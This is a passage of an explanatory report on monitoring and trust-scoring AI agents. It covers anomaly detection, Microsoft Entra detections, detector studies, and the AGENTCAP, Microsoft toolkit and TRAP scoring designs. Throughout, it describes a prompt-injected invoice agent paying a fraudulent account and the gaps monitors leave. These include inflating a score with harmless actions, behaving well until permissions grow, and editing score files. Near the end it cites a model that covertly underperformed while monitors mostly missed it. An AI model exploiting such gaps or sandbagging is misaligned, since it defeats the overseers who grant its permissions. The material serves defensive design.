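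The manufacturer could run a similar test before relying on such a tool. It could take an old trace with a known cause, remove the records that reveal the cause, and check whether the tool still reports one.

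## Detecting unusual agent behaviour

The manufacturer discovered the fraudulent payment only because the supplier rang. Security teams try to detect such incidents sooner by learning what usually happens and investigating departures from it. For employees, this practice is called user and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA), where the entities are devices and software accounts.

### Baselines for people

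Ghantasala, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data*, describe a design of this kind for logins, from work at the bank Wells Fargo. It has five steps:

1. The software collects each login's time, device, application, method and outcome over a period such as 14 days.
2. It works out a baseline for each user, each category of user (such as a job role) and each device.
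3. It scores new logins by how far they depart from these baselines and from the behaviour of the user's peers.
4. It raises an alert when a score passes a threshold, which the team sets according to how many alerts its analysts can handle.
5. Experts review the alerts and write rules that name the threat, such as password guessing or a misconfigured program.

Suppose a clerk in accounts payable always logs in from one laptop during office hours. A 3 a.m. login from a new phone would get a high score. A late login at the end of the quarter would get a lower score if the other clerks were working late too. The design keeps flagged logins out of the baseline, because otherwise an intruder could gradually make their activity look normal.

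The method is far from reliable, even when applied to people. Ghantasala and colleagues tested a reduced version on logins from Los Alamos that included a staged attack. It scored an attack login higher than an ordinary one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and about 76% for two simpler methods. *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (2026) describes a more cautious use, in which unusual behaviour only strengthens or weakens other evidence.

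### What is usual for an agent

An agent produces more to measure than a series of logins. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) suggests baselines for the tools each user and role normally needs, the order of calls, the volume of data and the times of access. It also suggests tracking how agents normally work together. For the invoice agent, the most useful features might look like this:

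| Feature | Usual | Departure | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool order | Lookup, bank check, approval, payment | Payment with no lookup | The agent looked up the supplier for an earlier invoice |
| Call volume | About 100 actions a day | 3,000 in an hour | A backlog after a holiday |
| Destinations | Supplier database, payment system | An unknown web address | A supplier's new invoice portal |
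| Arguments (a call's inputs) | Accounts in the supplier's file | A new account | The supplier changed banks |
| Data touched | One supplier's entry per invoice | Every supplier's entry | An annual check of the files |

In the fraud, only the tool-call arguments were unusual. The agent called its normal tools in the normal order, and one extra payment didn't affect the volume. A monitor that didn't receive the arguments, which OpenTelemetry omits by default, would have had nothing to flag.

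Some of the assumptions behind UEBA also don't hold for agents. The bank-check agent may exist for half a minute, too short to build up a history. The manufacturer could give all its bank-check agents a shared baseline, just as UEBA compares a new clerk with other clerks. But a baseline broad enough for every agent of one kind may hide unusual behaviour by one of them.

An agent's behaviour can also change suddenly when a provider updates its model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that providers update models without changing their names, and that an update meant for one task can alter behaviour on others. Even an unchanged model's answers vary from run to run, so the paper first measures this ordinary variation and then looks for larger shifts. When it finds none, it calculates how large a shift it could have missed. The method uses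 questions and answers, but a company could do something similar with tool calls by running the same 50 test invoices through the agent several times before and after an update.

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) likewise recommends repeated runs to establish a normal range for each kind of task. If the manufacturer found a real shift in the results from its test invoices, it could start a new baseline instead of investigating hundreds of alerts about the new model's usual behaviour.

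Unusual behaviour is harder to detect when an agent receives a new task, because its behaviour should change. *BekchiAI* (2026) describes a monitoring platform that compares the tools an agent planned to use with those it called. An agent asked to audit supplier files would plan to open all of them, so the platform wouldn't flag it when it did. This check can fail if the agent reads a malicious email before planning, because the plan may then include the attacker's steps.

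### The six detections in Microsoft Entra

Microsoft Entra ID Protection for agents, a commercial product, applies these ideas to agents with an Entra identity. In May 2026, Microsoft listed six detections. The last column below covers whether each would have flagged the invoice agent.

| Detection | Data behind it | In the invoice case |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar resource access | Resources the agent requests, compared with its usual ones | No, because it uses the payment system every day |
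| Sign-in spike | Number of sign-ins, compared with its usual frequency | No |
| Failed access attempt | Refused requests for resources it isn't authorised to use | No, because it was authorised to pay |
| Sign-in by risky user | The risk status of the person the agent signs in for | Only if Entra had already flagged the clerk |
| Confirmed compromised | An administrator's decision | Only after an investigation |
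| Microsoft Entra threat intelligence | Activity that matches known attack patterns | Only if the attacker's sign-ins matched one |

By these descriptions, only the first two compare an agent with its own past.

The product gives each agent a risk level of low, medium or high. Of the six detections, only a confirmed compromise has a fixed level, which is high. In its guidance for user accounts, Microsoft explains that the same detection can produce different levels, depending on how confident Microsoft is that somebody has compromised the account. A high level means strong confidence, and a low level means that anomalies exist but the evidence is weaker. The level doesn't measure possible damage, so an agent that books meeting rooms and an agent that can pay €20,000 could both have a medium level.

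All six detections were "offline" in May, meaning that Entra calculated them after the sign-in. Offline results can take up to 48 hours to appear in reports, which would be too late to stop a bank transfer. The product's move out of preview that summer doesn't show that any detection became faster. Customers can check the timing field that Microsoft gives each agent risk event, which can contain `realtime`, `nearRealtime` or `offline`. AdminDroid, a blog on managing Microsoft 365, describes blocking high-risk agents "in real time", but a block can begin only after Entra has detected the risk.

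According to *Microsoft Entra Documentation Changes* (2026), a daily log of edits to Microsoft's documentation, the product now also has a "Learning Mode" that suppresses behavioural alerts for new agents and for agents that have been inactive. While an agent is in this mode, a separate detection looks for clearly malicious behaviour. Learning Mode should prevent many false alarms, but an agent that runs for half a minute under its own identity might never leave it.

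According to the same edits, Entra attributes risky activity to the user when an agent acts with that user's delegated permissions. In the invoice case, the agent worked on the clerk's authority, so an alert about its behaviour would appear under the clerk's account. An analyst who checked only the list of risky agents would miss it.

Administrators can clear an alert in two ways, and the choice affects later alerts. "Confirm safe" tells the system to avoid flagging similar activity, while "Dismiss risk" lets the system keep flagging it. An administrator who wrongly confirms an attack as safe could make similar attacks harder to notice.

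### What sign-ins leave out

Entra's sign-in data, like any identity provider's log, can show that the invoice agent got access to the payment system, but not what the agent did there or what it had read before.

Microsoft acknowledges in its security guidance that Entra can't directly observe the software that runs an agent, and that software determines whether the agent checks who its users are. If a call never goes through Entra, Entra has no sign-in to assess.

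Other Microsoft products collect some of the information missing from Entra's risk level. Microsoft staff say the company's insider-risk software scores agents on their responses, the data they access and what they share. Microsoft Defender issues near-real-time alerts about agents and records their behaviour in a table that analysts can search.

### Three experiments on agent activity

Researchers have tested whether using the content of tool calls improves detection. Zavrak trained classifiers on two public collections of agent sessions (*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, 2026). Del Rosario trained a language model to recognise attacks in OpenTelemetry traces (*Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows*, 2026). Li, Hu and colleagues describe a system that Uber uses to monitor more than 10,000 agent sessions a day (*ADR*, 2026).

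| Experiment | Ordinary cases in the dataset | Attacks in the dataset | Attacks detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zavrak, RAS-Eval | 605 | 3,797 | 92.7% | 7.1% |
| Zavrak, ATBench | 502 | 497 | 64.3% | 27.4% |
| Del Rosario | 15 | 15 | 60% | 66.7% |
| Li and colleagues, ADR-Bench | 260 | 42 | 67% | 0% |

#### The value of content

Zavrak's most useful result is that a monitor detects attacks better when it can read the text of tool inputs and responses. With only the tool's name, the length of its response and a hash of its inputs, a classifier ranked an attacked session above an ordinary one 64% of the time. With the text, it did so 92% of the time. Even with the text, the classifier found only 37% of the attacks in one run when the attacker had changed nothing but a tool's input. The invoice fraud was this kind of attack, a normal payment call with the wrong account number.

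Zavrak also found that careless testing can make a detector look much better than it is. When the same tasks appeared in both the training and test data, the 64% rose to 90%, because the classifier had learned to recognise tasks rather than attacks. A company buying a detector should ask whether the vendor tested it on new tasks.

Neither collection closely resembles office work. RAS-Eval has six attacks for every ordinary session. All the attacks targeted one model, while the ordinary sessions came from eight, so the classifier may have partly learned the attacked model's writing style.

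#### A detector that suspected everything

Del Rosario's model could label a trace benign, suspicious or malicious, but it labelled none of the 30 traces benign. It called ten of the 15 ordinary traces malicious and the other five suspicious. The six attacks counted as missed were also labelled suspicious, so a team that investigated both suspicious and malicious traces would have had to open all 30.

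In one false alarm, an agent queried a database, made a PDF and emailed the report, and the model mistook this for data theft. Del Rosario blames the training data, about 90% of which concerned attacks, and reports that rewording the model's instructions didn't fix the problem. Thirty traces are too few to estimate either rate precisely, but this detector was clearly unusable without a person checking its output.

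#### The test closest to real work

ADR-Bench is the most realistic of these tests because Li and colleagues derived its tasks from Uber's own records, using 133 tool servers. Their detector compares an agent's actions with what the user asked for, rather than with a statistical baseline. It works in two stages. First, a language model runs a check that uses little compute and passes anything doubtful to a second model, which can read the tool's source code, look up known attacks and consult company policy. If a user asked for a summary of a support ticket and the agent read secret keys and contacted a website, the mismatch would be evidence of an attack.

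The detector missed a third of the attacks but raised no false alarms, whereas one competing system raised 40. Li and colleagues chose this balance because each false alarm at Uber starts an expensive investigation. But a detector with a true false-alarm rate of about 1% could also raise none in 260 tasks, and at Uber's volume that rate would mean around 100 false alarms a day. Uber collects the records hourly, so the detector usually finds an attack after it has happened.

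### Forty harmful actions among 43.2 million

A low false-alarm rate can still produce an impossible workload when attacks are rare. Suppose 40 of the 43.2 million actions that the imagined 500 agents take each day are harmful. A detector that catches 99% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones would perform better than anything in the table above, except for the zero in ADR-Bench. It would produce:

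- 40 × 0.99 = 39.6 true alarms
- 43,199,960 × 0.001 ≈ 43,200 false alarms

About one alarm in 1,100 would be real. Reviewing every alarm for one minute would take 90 people eight hours. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) reports that the median organisation receives roughly 100 security alerts a day and the largest approach 1,000. Catching every harmful action would add less than one true alarm, so improving detection wouldn't help. For half the alarms to be real, the detector would have to wrongly flag fewer than one in a million harmless actions.

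#### Grouping by session

Analysts can review whole sessions instead of single actions. If each session has 50 actions, there are 864,000 sessions a day. This example assumes that each harmful action falls in a different session.

Grouping alarms by session reduces analysts' work only if false alarms cluster. If the 43,200 false alarms were spread at random, they would affect about 42,200 sessions, and grouping would save almost no work. But one unfamiliar task can set off many alarms, and *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), which tests a detector for agents that leak information, found that flags cluster. If each affected session had ten false alarms, analysts would have 4,320 sessions to review.

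The team could also ignore sessions with only one flag. This would cut randomly spread false alarms to about 1,000 sessions, but it would miss about 95% of the sessions with a single harmful action, such as the one payment needed for the invoice fraud.

#### Adding a second signal and firm rules

The team could instead require a second signal of a different kind, such as email text that resembles instructions to the agent. If this signal appeared in 80% of the flagged sessions that were harmful and 5% of those that were harmless, 32 true alarms and 216 false ones would remain.

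Fixed rules can reduce the work left for statistical detection. Suppose three quarters of sessions only look things up in permitted systems and can't change anything or send data out. The company could log those sessions without raising alarms. In the same example, another rule, such as holding any payment to an account missing from the supplier's file, could stop half of the harmful actions.

| Method, each added to the one above | False alarms a day | Harmful actions caught, of 40 |
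|---|---|---|
| Judge each action alone | 43,200 | 40 |
| Group by session | 4,320 | 40 |
| Require a second signal | 216 | 32 |
| Check firm rules first | 54 | 36, of which rules stop 20 |

Analysts would then get about 70 alerts a day, which a small team could handle. The rules also catch some of the attacks that the second signal filtered out.

These later figures depend on invented rates, and the 5% is the most doubtful. If a new kind of task set off both signals in half of the flagged harmless sessions, the last row would show 540 false alarms. *Pre-Crime for Agents* found that requiring agreement from a second detector didn't help. The best pair caught 9 of 38 leaking sessions, while the first detector alone caught 10 with the same limit on false alarms. Exempting lookups would mean that nobody received an alert when an agent read files it had no reason to open. The payment rule would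 also delay genuine changes of account.

#### Evidence from a simulated company

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) measured the effect of combining signals in a simulated technology company with about 415,000 events a day. The simulated attacks involved employees, devices and software services, but not AI agents.

| Method | False alarms a day | Attacks found | Attacks found if analysts accept only ten false alarms a day |
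|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patterns of known attacks | 4,640 | 73% | 0% |
| Behaviour baselines | 317 | 56% | 7% |
| Rules with exceptions for known harmless activity | 62 | 60% | 52% |
| Combined signals, with rare ones counting more | 30 | 62% | 49% |
| Both of the above, with signals shared between linked accounts and devices | 19 | 71% | 71% |

To combine signals, Canale's software gives each one a weight *w* between 0 and 1 and updates the risk *r* with the formula

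r<sub>new</sub> = 1 − (1 − r)(1 − w)

A signal gets less weight the more often it fires. A signal with a score of 0.6 would have a weight of 0.55 if it fired once a day and 0.05 if it fired 100 times a day. Two of the rare signals together give a risk of about 0.79, which is above the alert threshold of 0.7. Two of the common ones give about 0.11, so analysts don't get an alert.

Canale's simulation had complete logs and reliable links between accounts, which few companies have. On real logs from Los Alamos, the same methods found staged attacks only once within the limit of ten false alarms. The best method in the table found 97% of attacks of the types that existed when Canale tuned the rules, but only 30% of attacks of the types Canale wrote later. With ten times as many people and ten times as much traffic, one of the combined methods found about half as many attacks within the same limit.

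Canale also had language models review the alerts. The models dismissed about 90% of the false alarms, but they also removed 31–44% of the detected attacks from the analysts' queue. Attackers could make this worse by writing a plausible excuse, such as an invented approval for an urgent repair, in a field the models read.

Canale reduced the damage with a firm rule that sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts and let the model, Gemini 4, dismiss others only when it was highly confident. False alarms fell from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. In the first three simulated periods, the model screened out no detected attacks. In three new periods, it screened out 4 of the 23 attacks that depended on its judgement.

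## How a trust score is computed and turned into permissions

Unlike alerts, which security analysts read and decide how to handle, a trust score usually goes straight to the software that grants permissions, so it can take effect before anyone has seen it. A trust-scoring system needs one rule for turning events into a score and another for turning the score into permissions.

### Where trust scores come from

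NIST described the general approach in 2020 in *Zero Trust Architecture* (Special Publication 800-207). Under zero trust, a network checks every access request, even one from inside the organisation. The software that grants or denies access uses a "trust algorithm", whose inputs are the request, what the organisation knows about the user and device, the resource's requirements, and reports of current threats.

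NIST separates two choices about the algorithm. It can check a list of conditions, or it can add up weighted evidence and compare the total with a threshold. It can also judge each request alone or take recent history into account. The invoice agent could face any of the four combinations:

| | Each request alone | With recent history |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions | Pay only accounts in the supplier's file | Suspend the agent after ten refused requests |
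| Score | Add up points for the login, the device and the time of day | Add up points for the agent's behaviour over past weeks |

NIST prefers algorithms that use history, because an attacker who stays within an account's permissions can pass every check when each is made separately. Its example is an HR employee who normally opens 20 to 30 records a day and suddenly opens more than 100.

Scores for past behaviour are older than zero trust. In the 1990s, eBay began showing the ratings traders had received in earlier deals. In 2002, Jøsang and Ismail's *The Beta Reputation System* proposed the formula (p + 1) / (p + n + 2), where p counts good experiences and n counts bad ones. A newcomer scores 0.5, and a trader with eight good deals and no bad ones scores 0.9. Jøsang and Ismail also let older ratings count for less. A well-known weakness of such systems is that, if new names are easy to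 get, anyone with a bad score can start again under a new one.

### AGENTCAP: slow gains and fast losses

The simplest of three recent designs for AI agents is part of AGENTCAP, the permission system whose gateway checks a signed token before each tool call. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao give every agent a score *t* between 0 and 1 and update it after each outcome:

- after a normal outcome, t′ = t + r(1 − t)
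- after an anomalous outcome, t′ = t(1 − d)

By default, an agent's score starts at 0.8, *r* is 0.01 and *d* is 0.3. A normal outcome therefore closes 1% of the gap between the score and 1, while an anomaly removes 30% of the score. An outcome counts as anomalous if AGENTCAP refused the request, or if the surrounding software labelled a completed call as anomalous.

In the example policy for a bank, an agent needs a score of at least 0.8 to send money. Three anomalies in a row would have these effects:

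| Event | Score | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.800 | The agent may send money |
| First anomaly | 0.560 | It may no longer send money |
| Second anomaly | 0.392 | It loses all permission to change data |
| Third anomaly | 0.274 | It loses every permission and goes into a sandbox |

To find how long recovery takes, one can follow the gap between the score and 1. At 0.392 the gap is 0.608, and each normal outcome multiplies it by 0.99. The agent is back at 0.8 when the gap has shrunk to 0.2:

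0.608 × 0.99<sup>n</sup> ≤ 0.2, so n ≥ ln(0.2 / 0.608) / ln(0.99) ≈ 110.6

That means 111 normal outcomes, which would take the invoice agent more than a day at about 100 actions a day. An agent that takes one action a second would need less than two minutes, because the rule counts outcomes regardless of time or importance. An attacker who controlled a fast agent could restore its score with harmless lookups.

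A long good record helps an agent very little. After a thousand normal outcomes, its score would be almost exactly 1, and four anomalies in a row would then lower it to 0.7, 0.49, 0.343 and 0.240. The agent would enter the sandbox after the fourth anomaly, one later than a new agent would.

Counting refusals as anomalies could also disable an agent that has done nothing wrong. Suppose a false alarm lowers the invoice agent's score from 0.8 to 0.560. The agent handles the next invoice with three normal calls and then asks to pay. AGENTCAP refuses because the score is below 0.8, and the refusal counts as an anomaly that lowers the score to 0.401. The same happens with the following invoice, which lowers the score to 0.293. The example policy puts an agent in the sandbox below 0.3, so one false alarm and two ordinary invoices have disabled it. Every further request would bring another refusal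 and a lower score, and a person would have to release the agent. A company could avoid this by having the harness check the score before it asks to pay, or by not counting refusals caused only by the score.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested 23 settings, changing one number at a time. Depending on the settings, agents entered the sandbox after one to ten anomalies. Each trial included only one legitimate request, which always went through, so the test can't show which settings would suit an agent that makes a hundred such requests a day.

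### Microsoft's toolkit: several rules under one name

Microsoft released its open-source Agent Governance Toolkit in April 2026. According to Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit*, the toolkit scores agents from 0 to 1000 and sorts them into five tiers. The exact rule is unclear because Microsoft's documents contradict each other.

Microsoft's specification *AgentMesh Identity and Trust* computes the trust score from five weighted parts: compliance with policy (25%), security (25%), quality of output (20%), efficient use of resources (15%) and dealings with other agents (15%). Each part is a moving average in which the newest signal counts for 10% and the previous value for 90%. In Microsoft's tutorial *Advanced Trust & Behavior Monitoring*, a successful task sends a perfect signal for both compliance and quality, while a failed task sends a zero for quality only, because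 the agent may still have followed the rules.

The table below shows how a new agent's first two tasks would change its score if every part starts at its midpoint. The parts are on the same scale as the total.

| | Compliance | Quality | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New agent | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| After one success | 550 | 550 | 522.5 |
| After one failure | 550 | 495 | 511.5 |

The agent's score has risen after one success and one failure. The effect is larger over many tasks because failures never reduce the compliance part. An agent that completed one task in ten would eventually average about 545, which is higher than the score of an agent that had done nothing. An agent would reach 700, the start of the "trusted" tier, after completing 21 tasks without a failure.

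These figures assume that the other three parts receive no signals, as would happen in the tutorial's complete example, which reports only successes and failures to the scoring software. A company using the toolkit would have to supply the security and policy signals itself.

A separate rule applies to serious events. An agent that commits a violation loses up to 100 points, depending on the severity, and agents that have worked with it lose points too. For example, the invoice agent would lose points if the bank-check agent broke a rule. In the tutorial's example, an agent loses 50 points for a violation of medium severity, and an agent that had worked with it loses 7.5.

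#### Losing trust while idle

In every version of the toolkit's documentation, an agent loses trust if it produces no evidence of good behaviour, but the rate varies greatly. The identity specification deducts two points for every hour since the last positive signal, down to a minimum of 100. Microsoft's *Trust Score Calibration Guide* deducts nothing for the first seven days and two points a day after that, and an agent can't fall below the bottom of the next tier down.

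Under the specification, an invoice agent with a score of 750 that sat idle from 6 p.m. on Friday to 8 a.m. on Monday would fall to 626 and drop out of the trusted tier. A payroll agent that ran once a month would fall from 750 to 100 between runs. Under the guide, the invoice agent would lose nothing over the weekend, and the payroll agent would still have 704 after 30 days.

Two more documents add further versions: Microsoft's *AgentMesh Trust and Coordination* (2025), a draft specification, and Microsoft's *Trust and Identity*, another tutorial.

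| Document | Parts of the score | Loss while idle | Lowest "standard" score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity specification | Five | Two points an hour | 500 |
| Monitoring tutorial | Five | Two points an hour | 400 |
| Coordination specification | Five | Left to the developer | 500 |
| Calibration guide | Four | Two points a day after a week | 500 |
| Identity tutorial | Four, with weights that add up to 85% | Some, at no stated rate | 500 |

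Other versions of the software calculate scores differently. Microsoft describes the scoring in the TypeScript version as Bayesian, like Jøsang and Ismail's formula. AgentMesh's package page shows an agent's score rising from 820 to 838 for one task, through fixed gains of 10, 5 and 3 points. To explain an agent's score to an auditor, a company would have to read the code of the exact version it ran.

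#### From a score to a permission

*Agent Governance Toolkit* (mosiddi, 2026), a post on a Microsoft blog, maps scores to four "rings", a term from processor design. Below 400, an agent can only read, inside a sandbox. From 400 it can use ordinary tools within its assigned scope, from 700 it can coordinate other agents, and from 900 it has full access and can change policies. According to the post, new agents start in the lowest ring and earn their way up, but the documented starting score of 500 would put them one ring higher.

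The calibration guide sets thresholds for single actions instead, and offers three sets of them. These are some of the minimum scores:

| Action | Conservative | Moderate | Permissive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read data | 300 | 200 | 100 |
| Write data | 600 | 500 | 300 |
| Send email | 700 | 600 | 400 |
| Deploy software | 800 | 700 | 500 |
| Administer systems | 950 | 900 | 800 |

Someone has to decide what each trust score allows. An agent with a score of 650 could write data but not send email under the conservative set, while the permissive set would let it deploy software.

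A Japanese walkthrough, *Agent Governance Toolkit の Agent Trust によるエージェント信頼性管理*, shows how much of the scoring and enforcement falls to the developer. Its example weather agent starts with a score of 500, and the developer deducts 150 points for a simulated anomaly. When the agent then tries a second lookup, for Seattle, the toolkit's policy engine allows it, but a check the developer wrote inside the weather tool blocks it. The sample stores scores in an ordinary file, which an agent might be able to edit if it could run shell commands under the same account. The article suggests a shared database for real use. The policy engine's events also identify the agent by a different name from the one attached to its score.

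### TRAP: a sharp fall lowers authority at once

The third design, the Trust-Responsive Authorization Policy (TRAP), takes a trust estimate from elsewhere and concentrates on what to do with it. Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, combine trust *T*, the stability of the agent's operation *S* and the risk of its situation *R* into one measure of readiness:

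g = 0.5T + 0.3S − 0.2R

All three inputs lie between 0 and 1. Readiness of 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80 marks the boundaries between six levels of authority, numbered 0 to 5. At each interval the policy applies the first of these cases that fits:

1. If readiness has fallen by more than 0.10 since the last interval, the agent drops at once to the level that matches its new readiness, unless it is already lower.
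2. If readiness is at least 0.05 above the top of the agent's current level, the policy counts one good reading. After three in a row, the agent rises by one level and the count starts again.
3. Otherwise the agent keeps its level, and the count returns to zero.

The following invented case shows an agent that has one bad interval and then returns to exactly its earlier condition.

| Interval | T | S | R | Readiness | Level | Reason |
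|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.536 | 3 | Starting level |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.240 | 1 | Readiness fell by 0.296 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.536 | 1 | First reading above 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.536 | 1 | Second reading |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.536 | 2 | Third reading |
| 6 onwards | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.536 | 2 | Level 3 needs 0.55 |

The agent regains one level and then stays at level 2 as long as its trust, stability and risk don't change. An agent with the same values that never had the bad interval would still be at level 3.

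The difference comes from the margin of 0.05. An agent needs readiness of 0.55 to rise to level 3 but can stay there with much less, so between those two points its level depends on its previous level. Shihab and colleagues built histories that ended in 50 chosen conditions, and in all 50 the policy could leave agents three levels apart. In ordinary simulated operation, about half of the recurring conditions appeared at more than one level. To explain why only one of two agents in the same condition is allowed to make payments, an auditor would need both agents' histories.

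The margin also prevents an agent from rising from level 4 to level 5. The move requires readiness of 0.85, but even perfect trust, perfect stability and no risk give only 0.80. An agent can hold level 5 only if it starts there with those scores.

#### A hundred simulated histories

Shihab and colleagues tested TRAP on 100 simulated histories, each 100 intervals long. Conditions worsened at interval 40 and began to recover at interval 60. They compared TRAP with a symmetric rule and a static rule. The symmetric rule needs three readings in a row to lower a level as well as to raise one, and the static rule never changes the starting level.

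When conditions worsened suddenly, TRAP lowered the agent's level in the same interval, while the symmetric rule took two intervals longer. TRAP began to restore authority after an average of 10.7 intervals of recovery, compared with 17.1 for the symmetric rule. This difference came from about a third of the histories; in the rest, both rules began restoring authority at the same time. A version of TRAP that used only risk began restoring authority after 2.3 intervals, but it granted 24% of its promotions while conditions were still bad.

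The same decline was then spread over 5, 10 or 20 intervals. The table shows how many of the 20 bad intervals the agent spent at a higher level than its readiness justified.

| Rule | Sudden fall | Over 5 intervals | Over 10 | Over 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAP | 0.81 | 18.92 | 18.15 | 15.89 |
| Symmetric | 9.79 | 10.12 | 10.28 | 9.85 |
| Static | 19.85 | 19.05 | 17.89 | 15.41 |

When readiness declined gradually, TRAP did no better than a rule that does nothing. TRAP can lower an agent's level only when readiness falls by more than 0.10 in one interval, and a total fall of about 0.3 spread over five intervals is roughly 0.06 per interval. Only four of the 100 histories still contained a large enough drop. In the other 96, every agent kept its full authority however low its readiness went. The symmetric rule compares readiness with the level's boundary, so it responds to slow declines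 as well as sudden ones, although it steps down only one level at a time.

The result also depends on how often the software measures readiness, and more frequent monitoring would make this rule less safe. If readiness falls by 0.3 in an hour, a company that measures hourly will see one sharp drop, while one that measures every ten minutes will see six small drops and do nothing.

Shihab and colleagues suggest keeping the immediate restriction and adding a second trigger that applies whenever readiness is too low, but they haven't tested it. AGENTCAP already compares its score with fixed thresholds, so many small losses have the same effect as one large loss. It still needs something to label the outcomes as anomalous.

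These tests used random numbers as inputs, not data from real agents, and the levels had no permissions attached. "Excess authority" therefore measures departure from TRAP's own scale, not how much damage an agent could have done.

### Weights that nobody has checked against incidents

All of these formulas contain numbers that somebody chose. AGENTCAP's limit of three strikes, for example, is arbitrary. Shihab and colleagues describe TRAP's weights and boundaries as design values that they didn't calibrate, and the average recovery time ranged from 10.0 to 12.6 intervals when they used other weights. Microsoft gives compliance 25% of the score in one document and 35% in another.

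To validate a score, a company would have to show that agents with low scores go on to cause more harm than agents with high ones. *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (Hood, 2026), an individual proposal for exchanging such scores, compares them with credit ratings and leaves the formula to the issuer. Lenders can check credit ratings against repayment records for a very large number of loans, but serious incidents with agents are rare, and a company will probably change the agent after each one, so comparable evidence would take a long time to collect.

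Adding weighted parts together also lets high marks on some parts make up for a very low mark on another. Under Microsoft's five weights, an agent with the worst possible security mark and perfect marks for everything else would score 750 and count as trusted. Under TRAP, an agent in a situation of maximum risk would have a readiness of 0.6 if its trust and stability were perfect, which is enough for level 3. A company could prevent this by setting a minimum for each part as well as for the total.

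### No history, or the wrong history

A new agent has no record, so its first score is a guess. AGENTCAP's default of 0.8 is just enough to send money under the example banking policy. A new agent can therefore make a payment as soon as it has permission to check the account balance, which the policy requires first. Under Microsoft's calibration guide, an agent starts at 600 if it has a registered identity and a verified sponsor, 450 if it has no sponsor, and 200 if the company found it running unregistered. An agent created by a trusted agent starts with 70% of its parent's score. If the invoice agent had 750, each bank-check agent it created would start with 525.

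Starting again under a new name is a problem here too. If an agent's score had dropped to 250, a developer might find it easier to delete the agent and register it again at 500 or 600 than to work out what went wrong. Microsoft's identity specification stops an agent from creating children with a higher score than its own limit, but that wouldn't stop a person from re-registering one. The ownership register would help if it kept entries for deleted agents. Under the same specification, software that can't look up an agent's score uses the default of 500, so an outage could also give more permissions to an agent that had earned only 200.

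Even a long record may be out of date, because when a provider updates a model, the agent keeps its name and a score based on the old model's behaviour. None of the three formulas includes the model's version. The manufacturer could lower the score to its starting value after each update and let the agent rebuild it, or first run its test invoices through the updated agent and lower the score only if the agent's behaviour had changed.

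An agent's record also covers only the kinds of work it has done. A thousand correct payments under €500 are weak evidence about a payment of €18,400, yet the formulas count a trivial lookup and a large transfer equally unless someone weights them differently. An attacker could exploit this by making a compromised agent behave well until its permissions grew. Microsoft's calibration guide limits gains to 50 points a day and requires seven days of observation before a promotion. These limits slow such an attack, but they also delay promotions for uncompromised agents.

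The invoice fraud shows a more basic problem, which is that a high score doesn't protect against text the agent hasn't read yet. The agent had behaved well in the past, and the danger came from one email. The agent then called its usual tools and the payment system accepted the transfer, so the scoring rules in both AGENTCAP and Microsoft's toolkit would count it as a success and raise the score unless somebody flagged it. Nobody had a reason to flag it until the supplier rang three weeks later.

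A trust score can reflect only behaviour that was detected. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that one of its models had covertly done worse work on some tasks and that the company's monitors had mostly missed it.

### The case for fixed rules

A rule about an action can prevent much of what a trust score is supposed to prevent, and do so more directly. For example, AGENTCAP's separate check on where an account number came from would have blocked the fraudulent payment whether the agent's score was 0.8 or 1.

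AGENTCAP's test results also don't show how much its trust score contributes, because Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran no version without it. Trust is one of seven conditions that the system checks before it issues a token. On AgentDojo, a standard test with 949 attempted attacks, AGENTCAP cut the attack success rate from 33.2% to 0% for an agent using GPT-5.4, and from 45.6% to 5.1% for one using the older GPT-4o. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao attribute the attacks that still succeeded to goals that needed no tool, inputs that the policy didn't protect and sources that it failed to label. For the last two, they recommend finding the gaps in the policy.

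Fixed rules are also easier to explain. A clerk can act on "The account isn't in the supplier's file" but not on "The agent's score is 0.79". To check a decision based on a score, an auditor would have to reconstruct every event that had changed the score. AGENTCAP helps by storing the score in each token it issues, but the events behind it are still scattered through the log. With a fixed rule, the auditor needs only the request, the policy version and the facts used to apply the rule.

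Changing an agent's permissions can itself cause failures. A false alarm that nobody has reviewed might stop the invoice agent from making payments it could make the day before. If staff raise the score by hand whenever work piles up, it will soon reflect their workload instead of how far the agent can be trusted.

### What a score remembers

Supporters of scoring reply, reasonably, that many attacks are visible only across several actions. Microsoft's policy engine is stateless, so it judges each action without reference to earlier ones. It would refuse an agent's thousandth attempt to read secret files in the same way as the first, and an attacker could keep looking for a gap in the rules without penalty. In AGENTCAP, each refusal lowers the score, so an agent that probes the policy soon loses permissions it already had. Microsoft makes a broader claim in its announcement, calling dynamic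 scoring "a much better model" than dividing agents into trusted and untrusted, but offers no measurements to support it.

A system can also use simple counters, rather than a blended score, to take an agent's history into account. Microsoft's coordination specification also contains three such rules, which quarantine an agent that makes more than 100 calls in a minute, fails 20 times in a row or receives ten refusals. These rules belong in NIST's "conditions with recent history" category, and anyone can understand why one of them was triggered. They would catch an agent that was probing for gaps about as well as AGENTCAP's score would.

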